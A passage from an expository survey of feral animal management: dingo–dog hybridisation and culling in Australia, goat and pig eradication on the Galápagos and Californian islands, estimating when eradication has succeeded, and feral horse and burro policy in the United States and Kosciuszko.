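Weeks and colleagues went furthest in denying hybridisation, but their tests could have missed some. One test found that New Guinea singing dogs shared more DNA with domestic dogs than dingoes did, but dingoes could still have some dog ancestry. Another estimated that dogs contributed 20% of the ancestry of the Alpine population in south-eastern Australia, but this was not statistically significant, and they treated it as no different from zero. They are probably right that the 2015 survey exaggerated hybridisation, but wrong to call hybrids a myth.

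Souilmi and Ravishankar (2026), in *Pilot Project Final Report*, explain why the 2023 method could err the other way. If all the dingoes in a region already have some dog ancestry, software that groups living animals may treat the mixture as typical of dingoes. Comparing them with dingoes that died before 1788 avoids this problem. The report also found that the old microsatellite test was unreliable for individuals. One Victorian animal was 63% dingo by that test and 80.1% by the new method. The 47 animals are too few to give a reliable average for any state, though Ravishankar, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Paleogenomics‐Informed Inferences of European Dog Admixture Enables Scalable Dingo Conservation*, say the method works with only 10,000 markers, which would make large surveys affordable.

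### Did culling spread dog genes?

Dog DNA in dingoes breaks into shorter pieces with each generation, so the length of the pieces shows roughly when the mixing happened. Scarsbrook, Cairns and colleagues, in *The impacts of European arrival on Australian dingoes*, found that most of the mixing coincided with the start of large-scale culling in the 1960s, when governments began dropping poisoned meat from aircraft. Culling may have broken up packs and left survivors without dingo mates, as hunting has done with wolves in Europe. Souilmi and Ravishankar put the start of mixing earlier, 50 to 150 years before the animals were sampled, with a peak in the 1950s and 1960s. They also found more dog ancestry where more people live. The south-east has both more dogs and heavier culling than the north-west, so the effect of culling is hard to separate from the effect of having more dogs nearby.

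If culling does encourage interbreeding, it undermines its own justification, because officials have defended it partly as a way to remove hybrids.

Dog genes may also benefit dingoes. Scarsbrook and colleagues found that dingoes before 1788 were more inbred than most modern breeds, and that natural selection seems to have favoured some of the dog DNA. Weeks and colleagues found little or no sign of dog ancestry in Victoria's Mallee dingoes, but this isolated population had only half the genetic diversity of Alpine dingoes. They think it could soon die out, and recommend bringing in dingoes from elsewhere.

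### "Dingo" or "wild dog"?

Governments and farm groups often say "wild dog" for any free-living dog, whether dingo, hybrid or stray. Souilmi and Ravishankar, in their report for the National Wild Dog Action Plan, define it as a practical term for an animal of unknown ancestry. This makes sense for sheep farmers, who lose the lamb whichever kind of dog kills it. Cairns, Crowther and colleagues object to the term in *The myth of wild dogs in Australia*. They and other conservation scientists think it hides the fact that most of the animals people kill are dingoes. UNSW (2023) made the same point about lethal control when it announced the 2023 results.

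Whether an animal is called a dingo or a wild dog affects its legal protection. According to Weeks and colleagues, Victoria considers the dingo a threatened species but treats wild dogs and hybrids as vermin. A trapper cannot see ancestry, so the same animal could be protected or a pest depending on a laboratory test and on how much dog DNA the law allowed. South Australia, Queensland and New South Wales avoided this problem by classing dingoes on the sheep side of the fence as wild dogs, and killed them in large numbers. Genetic methods cannot settle how much dog ancestry should disqualify an animal from protection.

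Graziers' views depend partly on what they raise. Sheep are easy prey. Cattle are harder to kill and have more grass to eat if dingoes eat kangaroos, so some cattle farmers tolerate dingoes. In Victoria, livestock losses came to about A$112,000 in 2017–18, or 0.86% of the A$13 million in direct costs of dingo management. Opponents of culling cite this as evidence of waste, but the losses might have been much larger without control.

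Many Aboriginal people regard dingoes as kin, and dingoes feature in their ceremonies and songlines, the sung routes that link places across the country. It may matter little to them whether an animal has 100% or 88% dingo ancestry. Cairns and colleagues also want policy to move away from purity, and recommend large, connected populations in which natural selection can remove harmful dog genes and keep useful ones.

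### When might a feral population count as native?

The simplest criterion for whether a species is native is how long it has been present. Australia's main federal environment law, the Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act of 1999, counts any species that was present before 1400 as native. Dingoes arrived more than 2,500 years before that date, while cats and rabbits arrived after it. A fixed date is easy to apply but arbitrary. A stricter criterion is that a species must have arrived without human help, which the dingo can never meet.

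Biologists could instead ask whether a population has become distinct. Dingoes breed once a year, unlike most dogs, and have unusually flexible joints that suit rough country. But distinctness alone is too broad a test, because Australia's feral rabbits have also evolved since 1859 and few ecologists would call them native.

A better test may be what would happen if the animals disappeared. If Letnic and Johnson are right, removing dingoes would now harm native species, and no other large predator remains on the mainland to replace them. If Allen is right, removing them would matter much less. The same test would count against a feral population that still drives native species towards extinction, however old it is.

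Göttert and Perry show how hard it is to apply such criteria consistently. They reject a proposal to treat Hawaii's feral Japanese quail as wild birds because the quail probably lost genetic variety in captivity, and because they compete with native species and have changed the food web. Yet they call the dingo "fully wild", although it was highly inbred before 1788 and may have helped wipe out the thylacine on the mainland.

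## How are feral goats and pigs removed from islands?

Removing goats and pigs from an island usually helps native species, whereas removing dingoes from mainland Australia might harm them. By 2004 hunters had eradicated feral goats from more than 100 islands (Campbell, Donlan and colleagues, 2004, *Eradication of feral goats Capra hircus from Pinta Island, Galápagos, Ecuador*). They had also cleared feral pigs from at least 25 (Cruz, Donlan and colleagues, 2005, *Conservation action in the Galápagos*). Killing most of the animals is fairly cheap, but finding the last few is expensive, and people sometimes bring the animals back.

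### What goats and pigs do to islands

Goats eat the plants that other animals need for food and cover. The Galápagos rail, a small bird that hides in thick vegetation, had not been recorded on the island of Floreana since the late 1980s. It reappeared after hunters removed the goats and the plants grew back. On Santiago, another Galápagos island, botanists had feared that the tree *Scalesia atractyloides* was extinct, but it recovered quickly once the goats were gone.

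Pigs do more varied damage than goats because they eat animals as well as plants. Cruz and colleagues report that the pigs on Santiago ate the eggs and young of giant tortoises and green turtles, as well as lizards and seabirds.

Some of the harm is indirect. People brought pigs to Santa Cruz Island, off southern California, in the mid-1800s. The island had no native burrowing mammals, so its plants and soil had never been exposed to constant digging. The pigs also churned up archaeological sites. They rarely ate the island fox, a small species found only on California's Channel Islands, but their piglets attracted golden eagles, which killed so many foxes that the species nearly died out.

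### Three conditions

In the mid-1990s two Australian government researchers, Bomford and O'Brien, in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, set out the conditions that campaigns still use. They define eradication as the complete and permanent removal of a wild population from a defined area by a fixed date. It is possible only if:

1. hunters remove animals faster than the population can replace them, however few are left;
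2. no new animals arrive;
3. hunters can reach every animal that is able to breed.

The first condition is hard to meet because survivors of a cull have more food, so they breed faster and live longer. Bomford and O'Brien cite estimates that culled populations grow by 75% a year for goats and 86% for pigs, compared with 20% for horses.

If an island's 1,000 goats increase to 1,750 in a year, hunters must kill 750 of them, or 43%, to keep the number level. At that growth rate, killing 60% each year leaves 700 goats after the first year and 490 after the second, and it takes about 20 years to get down to the last one. Killing 90% each year takes about four years. The slower campaign also kills more goats, about 3,500 compared with 1,900, because the goats have more time to breed.

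Now suppose that hunters kill 60% of the goats each year at first, but can find only 40% once fewer than 100 remain. After seven years there are 82 goats. The herd then grows by 5% a year, even though the hunters work as hard as before. The first condition therefore has to hold when animals are scarce as well as when they are plentiful.

The campaign on Raoul Island in New Zealand nearly failed because the goats that survived each annual cull learned to avoid hunters and dogs, and the vegetation grew back, which gave them more places to hide and enough food to double their birth rate. It took 12 years to remove the goats from 2,943 hectares, and 1,000 days of hunting to find the last one.

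The herd can also recover if the second or third condition isn't met. At 75% growth a year, six goats released unnoticed on a cleared island could become about 1,600 in ten years. At the same rate, if 20 of the original 1,000 goats live on cliffs that hunters can't reach, they could replace the whole herd in seven years.

Islands are the best places to meet the second condition, since the sea keeps new animals out. Bomford and O'Brien applied their conditions to goats on the Australian mainland and concluded that farm goats would keep escaping and that nobody could find the last wild ones. They wrote that no one had eradicated a well-established vertebrate pest from any continent. Feral pigs have since disappeared from a dozen US states, which suggests that a small or recently arrived population can be eradicated from part of a continent.

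### Why low effort failed on Santiago

Dropping poisoned bait once can clear an island of rats, but goats and pigs usually require several methods in turn, according to Landcare Research, a New Zealand research institute. The pig campaign on Santiago took so long partly because its organisers did not know this at first.

Santiago covers 58,465 hectares, about 30% of it bare lava. Rangers began controlling the pigs in 1968 to protect the beaches and nesting areas of turtles and tortoises. From 1974 to 1985 they put in only 250 to 500 hunter-days a year. They increased the effort in 1985 and again in 1989, when they killed 1,896 pigs. The next year they killed only 523 with a similar effort, and then they cut back. Cruz and colleagues blame the long delay in removing the pigs on these changes in effort. Easing off gave the remaining pigs time to recover, even if the smaller catch meant the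 campaign was working.

In the mid-1990s the national park started a more intensive campaign, with at least 1,500 hunter-days every year. It divided the island into blocks and kept teams of hunters and dogs there almost continuously. They cut 260 km of new trails through the dense highland vegetation, for a total of 580 km. They left the goats alone because the goats kept the plants short enough for hunters to get through.

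Poison killed relatively few pigs, but it killed some that hunters could not. Hunters left poisoned goat meat wherever they found fresh signs of a pig they had failed to kill. Pigs learned to avoid baits containing the poison 1080, possibly because they could smell the anti-vomiting drug mixed with it. On several occasions they ate the unpoisoned head of a goat carcass and left the rest. The hunters switched to warfarin in 1999, and every pig that ate it apparently died.

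The Santiago campaign removed more than 18,800 pigs. To keep hunters motivated when few pigs were left, it promised them a share of $12,000 if no pig turned up for 18 months after the last known kill. The bounty at Fort Benning, by contrast, paid hunters for each tail, which gave them a reason to stop when pigs became scarce.

### Helicopters on Isabela

Isabela, the largest of the Galápagos Islands, covers 458,812 hectares, nearly eight times as much as Santiago. The park and the Charles Darwin Foundation, a research organisation based in the islands, first eradicated the goats on Santiago, partly as practice. They then turned to northern Isabela, which a strip of lava more than 10 km long separates from the south. Carrion, Donlan and colleagues (2011), in *Archipelago-Wide Island Restoration in the Galápagos Islands*, compare the two campaigns, with costs in 2009 dollars:

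| | Santiago | Isabela |
|---|---|---|
| Goats killed by hunters on foot | 66,213 (83%) | 2,637 (4%) |
| Goats killed from helicopters | 12,192 (15%) | 55,657 (89%) |
| Goats killed with the help of Judas goats | 1,174 (1%) | 4,524 (7%) |
| Total killed | 79,579 | 62,818 |
| Duration | 64 months | 24 months |
| Cost | $6.4 million | $4.1 million |
| Cost per hectare | $110 | $9 |
| Cost per goat | $81 | $65 |

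On Isabela, two helicopters each carried two or three people with shotguns and rifles. The crews divided the island into blocks and hunted each one until they were killing fewer than five goats an hour, then merged neighbouring blocks and swept them again. Hunters on foot with dogs covered the places where thick vegetation hid goats from the air.

Goats that escaped the first pass soon learned to hide in bushes, caves and lava tunnels when they heard a helicopter, and pilots had to drop off shooters to reach them. Crews tried to kill every goat in a group because any that got away were harder to find the next time. For the same reason, people who trap pigs in the United States wait until the whole family group is inside the pen before closing it.

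Carrion and colleagues attribute much of the lower cost on Isabela to helicopters, along with the experience that crews had gained on Santiago. The cost per hectare exaggerates the improvement, however, because hunters removed about 1.4 goats per hectare on Santiago but only 0.14 on Isabela. The cost per goat fell by only a fifth. The Isabela figure also includes the south of the island, where some goats survived.

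EcoAméricas (2006) reported 120,000 goats on Isabela, nearly twice the number in the table. The table's figure is more reliable because the shooters counted the goats they killed.

### How Judas goats work

A Judas goat is a captured goat that hunters fit with a radio collar and release. Goats are sociable, so a lone goat looks for others, which spares hunters the hardest searching. The hunters follow the collar's signal and shoot the other goats, but leave the Judas goat alive so that it will lead them to more.

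From early 2005, crews released more than 700 Judas goats on Isabela, 2.25 km apart where there was vegetation and 3 km apart on open lava. Over 465 days they checked the collars by helicopter 5,470 times. They shot 3,439 goats they found with a Judas goat and another 1,085 they came across during the same flights. When they found two Judas goats together, they moved one to an empty area, because the pair might stop searching for other goats.

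The crews sterilised all the Judas goats and ended any pregnancies, so that releasing several hundred of them would not add kids to the population they were trying to eliminate. They also gave some of the females hormone implants that kept them in heat for long periods, to attract males. They called these females "Mata Hari" goats, after the dancer whom France executed as a spy in the First World War. Carrion and colleagues consider them critical to the success on northern Isabela, but do not report separate results showing how much better they did than ordinary Judas goats.

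The method depends on how social the animal is. Bomford and O'Brien thought it would not work for pigs, which are less gregarious than goats, but the campaign on Santa Cruz Island later showed that it could. The method may miss some goats when very few are left, including females that live and breed alone.

### The cost of the last animals

Removing the last 1,000 goats from Santiago took a year and a half and cost $2 million, a third of the campaign's budget. That averages $2,000 per goat, compared with about $50 for each of the 78,579 killed earlier. The very last goats cost more than $10,000 each to remove, and the last five on Raoul Island cost $10,000 each.

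The cost per goat rises as goats become scarce, because a hunter's day costs the same whether the hunter kills 50 goats or none. Hunters spend longer searching for each goat, and the survivors are the best at hiding. Stopping early to save money may waste everything already spent, because the population can recover within a few years.

Whether the final stage is worth paying for depends partly on how one values benefits in the distant future. Economists usually discount them. At a rate of 10% a year, a $100 benefit in 30 years is worth about $6 today. Bomford and O'Brien give a hypothetical case in which eradication pays for itself within 30 years without discounting, but not at 10%. Permanent control might then seem the better investment, though this comparison suits crop damage better than extinction, which is irreversible.

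### The people who brought goats back

Goats can return to a cleared island only if hunters missed some or somebody brings new ones. Carrion and colleagues count at least 12 deliberate introductions or reintroductions in the Galápagos since 1990, about one every 20 months. Some fishermen wanted a supply of meat, as did the sailors who first left goats there. Others had a grievance against the national park, which also manages the marine reserve and controls fishing there. At a protest in 2004, fishermen who wanted more permits put up a sign threatening to release goats on Fernandina, the only large island in the archipelago that had never had introduced herbivores.

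Removing reintroduced goats cost much less than the original campaigns. Someone put six goats on Santiago in 2009, three years after the park had declared it free of goats, and the park spent $32,393 to find and kill them, including the cost of monitoring. Responding to nine reintroductions across the islands cost about $267,000, roughly 2% of what the park and its partners had spent on removing goats. Keeping the cost low depended on noticing the goats early.

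The park responded by trying to eradicate goats from the whole archipelago, so that nobody would have any to move. The mainland is about 1,000 km away and Galápagos farmers do not breed goats, so people were taking them from the feral herds on inhabited islands. By 2011 hunters had reduced these herds, leaving small or moderate numbers on three islands. The park has also collected DNA from the remaining goats, which may show whether a goat found on a cleared island came from elsewhere or descends from survivors. Biologists use the same method to trace feral pigs that people have trucked across the United States.

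The plan removes the means of releasing more animals, but people still have a motive to do it. Any new rule on fishing could set off further releases, so the park has combined the hunting with longer-term work on education and local government.

### Pigs on Santa Cruz Island

The National Park Service and The Nature Conservancy, a charity that owns about three-quarters of Santa Cruz Island, took a faster approach there. They hired a specialist company, which fenced the 25,000-hectare island into five zones and cleared the pigs from one zone at a time. The fences let hunters concentrate their effort and kept pigs from returning to cleared land.

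In each zone the company used the methods that disturbed the pigs least first. Starting with the noisiest methods would have taught the survivors to avoid people while there were still many pigs left. Hindustan Times' *A California island had 5,000 feral pigs*, which summarises a study led by the ecologist John Parkes, reports that cage traps took 16% of the pigs, shooting from helicopters took 77%, and hunters with dogs took another 5%.

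The company then used Judas pigs, which it had sterilised and fitted with collars. After normal hunting ended, they led hunters to 43% of the remaining pigs, and the females were significantly better at this than the males. This was a small number of pigs, because the other methods had already accounted for 98% of the total.

The company removed 5,036 pigs in 411 days. The Los Angeles Times article *Island pig eradication completed* put the cost at $5 million, or about $990 per pig, 12 times the cost per goat on Santiago. The two figures are not directly comparable, because wages and prices are higher in California and the company had to build fences. Cost per animal also leaves out the value of speed. *A local eradication pilot study of methods for feral pig eradication*, which discusses plans for Auckland Island, south of New Zealand, notes that a slow campaign is more likely to fail because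 it has more time to lose its funding or public support.

Removing the pigs might not have been enough to save the foxes, because eagles that could no longer find piglets might have hunted more foxes. The two organisations therefore also bred foxes in captivity, according to the National Park Service's *Feral Pig Eradication Begins on Santa Cruz Island*.

### How do hunters know that none are left?

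Hunters on Santiago believed they had shot the last pig in April 2000. From July they placed unpoisoned goat carcasses at regular intervals across the island and returned 10 to 40 days later to see whether a pig had disturbed them. On the seventh trip they found signs of one more pig, which they poisoned in October. If they had stopped looking in April and the survivor had been a pregnant sow, they might have had to start again.

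When a search finds no animals, there may be none left, or the survivors may have learned to avoid detection. *Facing the dilemma at eradication's end* (2007) describes this problem in the campaign to remove pigs from Santa Cruz Island. To make it more likely that finding no pigs meant none were left, the managers cleared each zone quickly and used the quiet methods first, which gave the pigs less opportunity to learn.

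Researchers can also calculate how likely it is that any animals remain. *Quantitative Decision Support for Eradication* (Gormley, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a guide for people who run these campaigns, bases the calculation on the probability that hunters had already removed every animal before the search began and the probability that the search would have found an animal if one remained.

Suppose a campaign has an 80% chance of removing every animal, and a search has a 60% chance of finding survivors if there are any. Out of 100 such campaigns, 80 succeed and 20 leave survivors. The searches find survivors on 12 of those 20 islands and miss them on the other eight, so they find nothing on 88 islands, eight of which still have animals. If a search finds nothing, there is therefore a 9% chance (8 ÷ 88) that animals remain. If *p* is the first probability and *s* is the second, the probability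 that the island is clear after such a search is *p* ÷ (1 − *s*(1 − *p*)), which is 91% here.

A second search that is just as thorough would miss the animals on about three of the eight islands, which lowers the chance that any remain to about 4%:

| Searches that find nothing | Islands still with animals (of the original 100) | Chance that animals remain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20% |
| One | 8 | 9% |
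| Two | 3.2 | 4% |
| Three | 1.3 | 2% |

This assumes that an animal missed by the first search is as easy to find as any other. If the first search missed it because it avoids cameras, a second search with cameras will reveal little. The remedy is to change methods, for instance by searching with dogs after using cameras.

The starting probability is the weakest part of the calculation because it rests on judgement. If the hunters had thought their chance of success was only 50%, the search would have needed a 90% chance of finding any remaining animal to justify the same 91% confidence. David Ramsey, who co-wrote the guide, led a study of how confident managers on Santa Cruz Island could be of success, which set the starting value by combining the opinions of several experts. A similar analysis estimated that between one and four feral cats were left on California's San Nicolas Island,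 and hunters then found two, according to *Quantifying the success of feral cat eradication, San Nicolas Island, California*.

No search can rule out surviving animals, so managers have to choose when to stop. New Zealand declares an area free of bovine tuberculosis in wild animals once the estimated probability that it is free reaches 95%, and accepts that about one declaration in 20 may be wrong. The right threshold depends on the consequences of a mistake. It should be higher for a remote island, where restarting a campaign means bringing back helicopters and crews, than for a place that rangers visit every week.

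### Objections to the killing

The US Navy tried to shoot goats from helicopters on San Clemente Island, off California. A group called Give Our Animals Time (GOAT) sued, and the Navy had to limit itself to nonlethal methods, which did not work. The campaign eventually removed 29,000 goats, the largest goat eradication on any island before those in the Galápagos.

Opponents can object to both the number of deaths and the reason for them. The goats and pigs did not choose to live on these islands, and an animal killed to protect a rare plant suffers no less for it. The equipment for Isabela included 40 semi-automatic rifles and hundreds of thousands of rounds of ammunition, and EcoAméricas acknowledged that killing on this scale might seem egregious to anyone concerned with animal rights. *Tangles of Care*, a study of the Galápagos campaign, asks whether killing goats can itself be a form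 of care, since people did it out of care for the tortoises. Judas goats raise a further objection, because hunters repeatedly use an animal's need for company to find and kill its companions.

Supporters reply that leaving the goats alone also harms animals, since tortoises and ground-nesting birds lose their food and cover. They add that if people are going to kill goats at all, a short campaign is better than permanent control. In the example above, killing 90% of the goats each year led to 1,900 deaths, compared with 3,500 for the slower campaign, and under permanent control the killing would never end. This is a strong argument against slow campaigns and permanent control, but it does not answer someone who thinks people should not kill the goats at all. That person and the supporters disagree about how much the survival of a species should count against the lives of individual animals.

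### Side effects

The goats on Santiago had been eating an introduced blackberry, *Rubus niveus*. After hunters removed the goats, the blackberry spread through the highlands, helped by native birds that carry its seeds. The park had controlled invasive plants during the campaign, but not enough to prevent this, and it planned to look for an insect or disease that would attack the blackberry. Eradicating one introduced species can let another spread, so managers need to find out what the animals eat before removing them.

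The benefits can also be hard to measure. On California's Santa Rosa Island, other large grazing animals remained after hunters removed the pigs, and Lombardo and Faulkner (2002) warned that this might partly hide the recovery of native plants. In the Galápagos, a wet year can make an island greener whether or not it has goats. *Ecosystem implications of conserving endemic versus eradicating introduced large herbivores* tries to separate the effects of removing goats from those of protecting tortoises, which also graze, and identifies climate as the main complication. The rail's return to Floreana is more convincing evidence than a general increase in greenery, because it followed the recovery of the plant cover the bird needs.

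### Kangaroo Island

The largest recent campaign against island pigs is probably the one on Kangaroo Island in South Australia. Pigs lived on about 1,400 of the island's 4,430 square kilometres, an area more than twice the size of Santiago. Much of Kangaroo Island is farmland, unlike Santiago, and the pigs cost the local economy about A$1 million a year. Bushfires in the summer of 2019–20 cut their number from around 5,000 to about 500, and the national and state governments set aside A$2.66 million to eradicate the rest within three years.

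Hamnett, Saltré and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic population models to identify optimal and cost-effective harvest strategies*, used the campaign's records to simulate different rates of killing. In the simulations, hunters had to remove more than 80% of the pigs each year to cut the population to a tenth of its size in three years. Removing 60% a year achieved the same reduction in ten years, but at a higher total cost. They did not simulate complete eradication because they had no data on how much work it takes to find a pig when fewer than 200 remain, so the study leaves out the stage that was most expensive on Santiago.

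The records cover April 2020 to December 2021, when people killed 757 pigs, about 50% more than the estimated population at the start. Either the pigs bred quickly after the fires, or there had been more of them than anyone thought. Hunters shot some from helicopters, using heat-sensing cameras to find pigs hidden under cover. When Hamnett and colleagues published their study in 2024, the campaign to eradicate the pigs had passed its original deadline and was still under way.

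## Why are feral horses and burros protected by law?

Congress protected feral horses and burros (donkeys) because campaigners persuaded the public that the animals were part of American history. Killing one on federal land in the American West is a crime, while hunters on many islands may shoot feral goats from helicopters. Biology does not explain the difference, because all three descend from livestock that people released or lost. The law saved the herds but left officials with few ways to limit their numbers.

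### Velma Johnston's campaign

In 1950 Velma Johnston, a secretary in Reno, Nevada, saw blood dripping from a truck and followed it to a slaughterhouse. The truck was carrying mustangs, the free-roaming horses of the American West. Hunters chased them to exhaustion with aircraft and trucks, then sold them mostly for pet food.

Johnston first won a Nevada law against these hunts, but it did not cover federal land, which makes up more than 80% of the state. In 1959 Congress banned the use of aircraft and motor vehicles to hunt horses on public land. People could still capture them in other ways, so Johnston kept campaigning, and schoolchildren sent Congress thousands of letters. Both houses passed a stronger law in 1971 without a vote against it.

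In the Wild Free-Roaming Horses and Burros Act of 1971, the US Congress called the animals "living symbols of the historic and pioneer spirit of the West". The act banned people from capturing, branding, harassing or killing them, and put the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) and the Forest Service in charge of them. The protection applies only on those agencies' land, in areas where the animals lived in 1971.

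Congress amended the Act in 1978, after the herds had grown. Officials must now "immediately remove excess animals" from overpopulated areas. *Wild Horse & Burro Program* (2026), by the hunters' group Safari Club International, stresses this duty. BLM sets an upper limit for each herd based on how many animals the land can support alongside wildlife and livestock.

### Kleppe v. New Mexico

New Mexico soon challenged the Act. In 1974, after a rancher complained about burros on federal land, the state's livestock board rounded up 19 of them and sold them at auction under a state law that treated them as stray livestock. BLM demanded them back, and the state sued.

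A lower court sided with New Mexico. It reasoned that the Constitution's Property Clause, which lets Congress make rules for federal land, allowed Congress to protect the land from damage but not to protect the animals for their own sake. In 1976 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Kleppe v. New Mexico*. It held that Congress may protect wildlife on federal land and that the Act overrides state law there.

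The justices left open how far Congress could protect horses that stray onto private land. This matters in south-west Wyoming, where federal and private land alternate in square-mile blocks and ranchers do not want the horses. BLM planned to remove about 3,000 horses there, including two entire herds. Advocates sued, and a judge ruled that the agency had not followed the proper process, but did not rule out removing the herds. BLM then postponed the roundup until at least the summer of 2026, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Southwest Wyoming's wild horses will keep roaming, for now* (2025).

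### Are the horses native?

Many supporters of protection argue that horses are a native species that people brought back. The horse family evolved in North America over more than 50 million years. Some horses spread to Asia before the species died out in North America about 10,000 years ago. People may have helped cause the extinction. DNA from ice-age bones shows that the extinct North American horses were close relatives of the ones people later domesticated.

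Opponents reply that today's herds descend from Spanish, ranch and cavalry horses, not from animals that survived in the wild. The plants have also changed since the ice age, and most of the predators that could kill an adult horse are gone. Gray Thornton, president of the Wild Sheep Foundation, a hunting and conservation group, calls the herds "non-native" in an article by Moore. He notes that BLM land has about as many feral horses and burros as there are bighorn sheep in the United States, Canada and Mexico combined.

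Both sides of the debate over whether feral horses are native are partly right, since a feral population can belong to a species that once lived in the same place. But native status would not determine how many horses the land can support, because wildlife agencies also limit native elk and deer. The 1971 Act does not depend on native status either, since Congress protected the animals for their place in the history of the West.

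Burros have a weaker claim than horses to be native, because they descend from the African wild ass, which never lived in North America. Their defenders point out instead that the African wild ass is close to extinction, and that other animals drink from the wells burros dig in dry stream beds.

### How many must officials remove?

The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) estimated that 85,466 horses and burros lived on its land on 1 March 2026, compared with an upper limit of 25,592 (BLM, *Program Data*). Wild Horse Education's *Review of the 2026 BLM Wild Horse and Burro Population Estimates Report* (2026) puts horses at 271% of their limit and burros at 820%. More than half of the burros are in Arizona.

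The previous year's estimate was 73,130. Births alone probably do not explain the rise, because officials also removed several thousand animals between the two estimates, so the herds would have had to grow by more than a quarter in a year. Some estimates are old, and a new survey can add animals that were already there. The Bureau of Land Management's *2026 Wild Horse and Burro Population Estimates* (2026) lists 2011 as the year of the last survey of one Californian burro herd.

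BLM says herds can double about every four years, which is growth of 19% a year. An earlier federal count rose by 15% in a year, according to the Bureau of Land Management's *Wild Horse and Burro On-Range Population Estimates*. At 19%, officials would have to remove about 16,000 animals a year to keep today's population level, and at 15% about 13,000. The table shows how many animals there would be after five years, if officials removed the same number after each year's births:

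| Removed each year | After five years, 19% growth | After five years, 15% growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203,000 | 172,000 |
| 8,000 (about the 2025 total) | 145,000 | 118,000 |
| 14,378 (planned for 2026) | 98,000 | 75,000 |
| 20,000 (about the 2022 total) | 57,000 | 37,000 |

Food and water would probably slow growth before the population reached the highest of these numbers.

*Wild horse population estimate shows futility of BLM practice* (2026), by the advocacy group Return to Freedom, reports that BLM has removed more than 63,000 animals since 2021, yet the population is only 723 smaller. This is good evidence that the removals were too few to shrink the herds much, but they still had an effect, because there would be far more animals today without them.

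Advocates also dispute the limit. *America's Wild Horse Program Is Broken. Bureaucracy Keeps It That Way* (2026), a PJ Media opinion article, says BLM allows a few hundred horses in one part of Nevada where it leases grazing for 10,000 cattle and sheep. Ranchers say they manage their livestock carefully, while horses are harder to control (WXXI News' *Federal government thins the herds of wild horses in Colorado* (2026)).

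### Holding and adoption

BLM puts the animals it removes up for adoption or sale, and keeps the unclaimed ones in corrals and on leased pastures. From 2021 to 2025 it removed 63,187 animals and found homes for about 39,000. In May 2026 it held 58,025.

Keeping captured animals in holding cost $101 million in 2024, two-thirds of the programme's spending, while roundups cost $8 million. At about $1,700 per animal per year, a horse that lives another 15 years in holding costs about $25,000.

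Starting in 2019, the Bureau of Land Management paid people $1,000 for each animal they adopted. Adoptions rose from 3,158 in 2018 to 7,369 in 2021, but the New York Times found that some adopters were sending horses to slaughter auctions. A federal judge struck down the payments in 2025, and adoptions fell to 4,330 that year. Adoptions had already been falling for three years, so the ruling cannot be the only cause of the decline.

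If the population were at its limit, 19% growth would add about 4,800 animals a year, fewer than BLM has recently placed in private homes. But to reach that limit, officials would have to remove about 60,000 animals, plus any born in the meantime, and the holding facilities have room for only about 21,000 more.

### The vaccine

The contraceptive vaccine PZP contains proteins from the coating of pig eggs. A mare's immune system makes antibodies against them, and these also bind to her own eggs and block sperm. She usually needs two doses at first and then a booster every year.

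Researchers began darting mares with the contraceptive vaccine PZP on Assateague Island, off the coast of Maryland, in 1988, and found that it prevented about 90% of pregnancies. When managers later vaccinated most of the herd, it stopped growing within about two years. But after more than a decade it had shrunk by less than a quarter, partly because mares that did not have foals lived longer.

Small western herds have had mixed results with fertility control. Colorado's Spring Creek Basin, where a volunteer darts the mares, had 78 horses in 2026, just under its limit of 80, and BLM has not had to carry out a large removal there since 2011. Montana's Pryor Mountains, where officials have used PZP for many years, had 195 horses against a limit of 120.

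In 2013 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed BLM's programme. It found that herds were probably growing by 15 to 20% a year, and that removals might be keeping growth high by leaving more food for the remaining animals. It could not find a clear scientific basis for the herd limits. It recommended better counts and wider use of fertility control, and considered PZP one of the most promising methods.

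BLM has since improved its counts, and now surveys most herds with two sets of observers to estimate how many animals each missed. It has done much less on fertility control, with 509 treatments in 2013, 1,622 in 2022 and 921 in 2025. The population estimate has roughly doubled since 2013, though better counting probably explains some of the rise.

Most western horses avoid people and range over huge areas, so BLM says it cannot dart them. It has to round them up, treat them and release them. Suppose that for every 100 horses, 24 foals survive and 5 horses die each year, so the herd grows 19% a year. To stop this growth, births would have to fall by 79%, so a vaccine that is 90% effective would have to reach about 88% of the mares every year. Longer-lasting vaccines such as GonaCon, which blocks a hormone needed for ovulation, would reduce the work, but GonaCon also needs a booster to work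 well.

PJ Media reports that BLM plans to spend $30 million on fertility control, up from $6 million in 2024, at a cost of $1,500 per mare. At that price, the money would treat 20,000 mares, roughly two-thirds of the female horses on BLM land, but the actual number would probably be far lower because the $1,500 is for darting.

### Kosciuszko's heritage law

In 2018 the Australian state of New South Wales passed a law recognising the heritage value of the feral horses, known as brumbies, in Kosciuszko National Park. Across the Australian Alps, which include the park, the number of feral horses grew from 9,187 in 2014 to 25,318 in 2019, about 23% a year, according to Australian Alps National Parks' *Pest Horse Impacts to Australian Alps Catchments* (2025).

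The park's 2021 plan, made under the heritage law, required officials to cut the population to 3,000 by June 2027 and keep them within 32% of the park (NSW National Parks and Wildlife Service's *Amending the Kosciuszko National Park Wild Horse Heritage Management Plan*). The state had stopped shooting horses from helicopters in 2000, after a cull in another park caused an outcry. It allowed aerial shooting in Kosciuszko in 2023, while the heritage law was still in force. Of the 9,198 horses that officials removed between November 2021 and December 2025, they shot 6,041 from the air and rehomed 1,165, according to the NSW National Parks and Wildlife Service.

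The horse counts have been hard to interpret. Monaro Post's *Angus Taylor joins calls to save Brumbies* gives official estimates of 14,501 to 23,535 in 2022, 2,131 to 5,639 in 2024 and 6,476 to 16,411 in 2025. The government had paused aerial shooting in March 2025 because it thought the population was close to the target.

Opponents of the cull say that horses cannot breed fast enough to explain the rise. The midpoint of the estimates did nearly triple, which births alone could not have caused. But if there were 5,639 horses in 2024, growth of 23% would give about 6,900 in 2025, which is within the later range. The 2024 estimate may also have been too low. It was at least 11,700 below the 2023 average of 17,393 reported by PS News, yet officials removed only 9,198 horses in four years.

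The 2025 figure may be too high. Surveyors estimate how many horses they missed partly from how quickly sightings fall with distance from the helicopter. One expert who reviewed the survey doubted that sightings fell as steeply as it assumed, and thought differences between observers had quite possibly inflated the total (NSW National Parks and Wildlife Service's *Kosciuszko National Park 2025 wild horse abundance estimates peer review reports* (2026)). These doubts justify caution about the total, but they do not support campaigners' belief that only about 1,000 horses remain.

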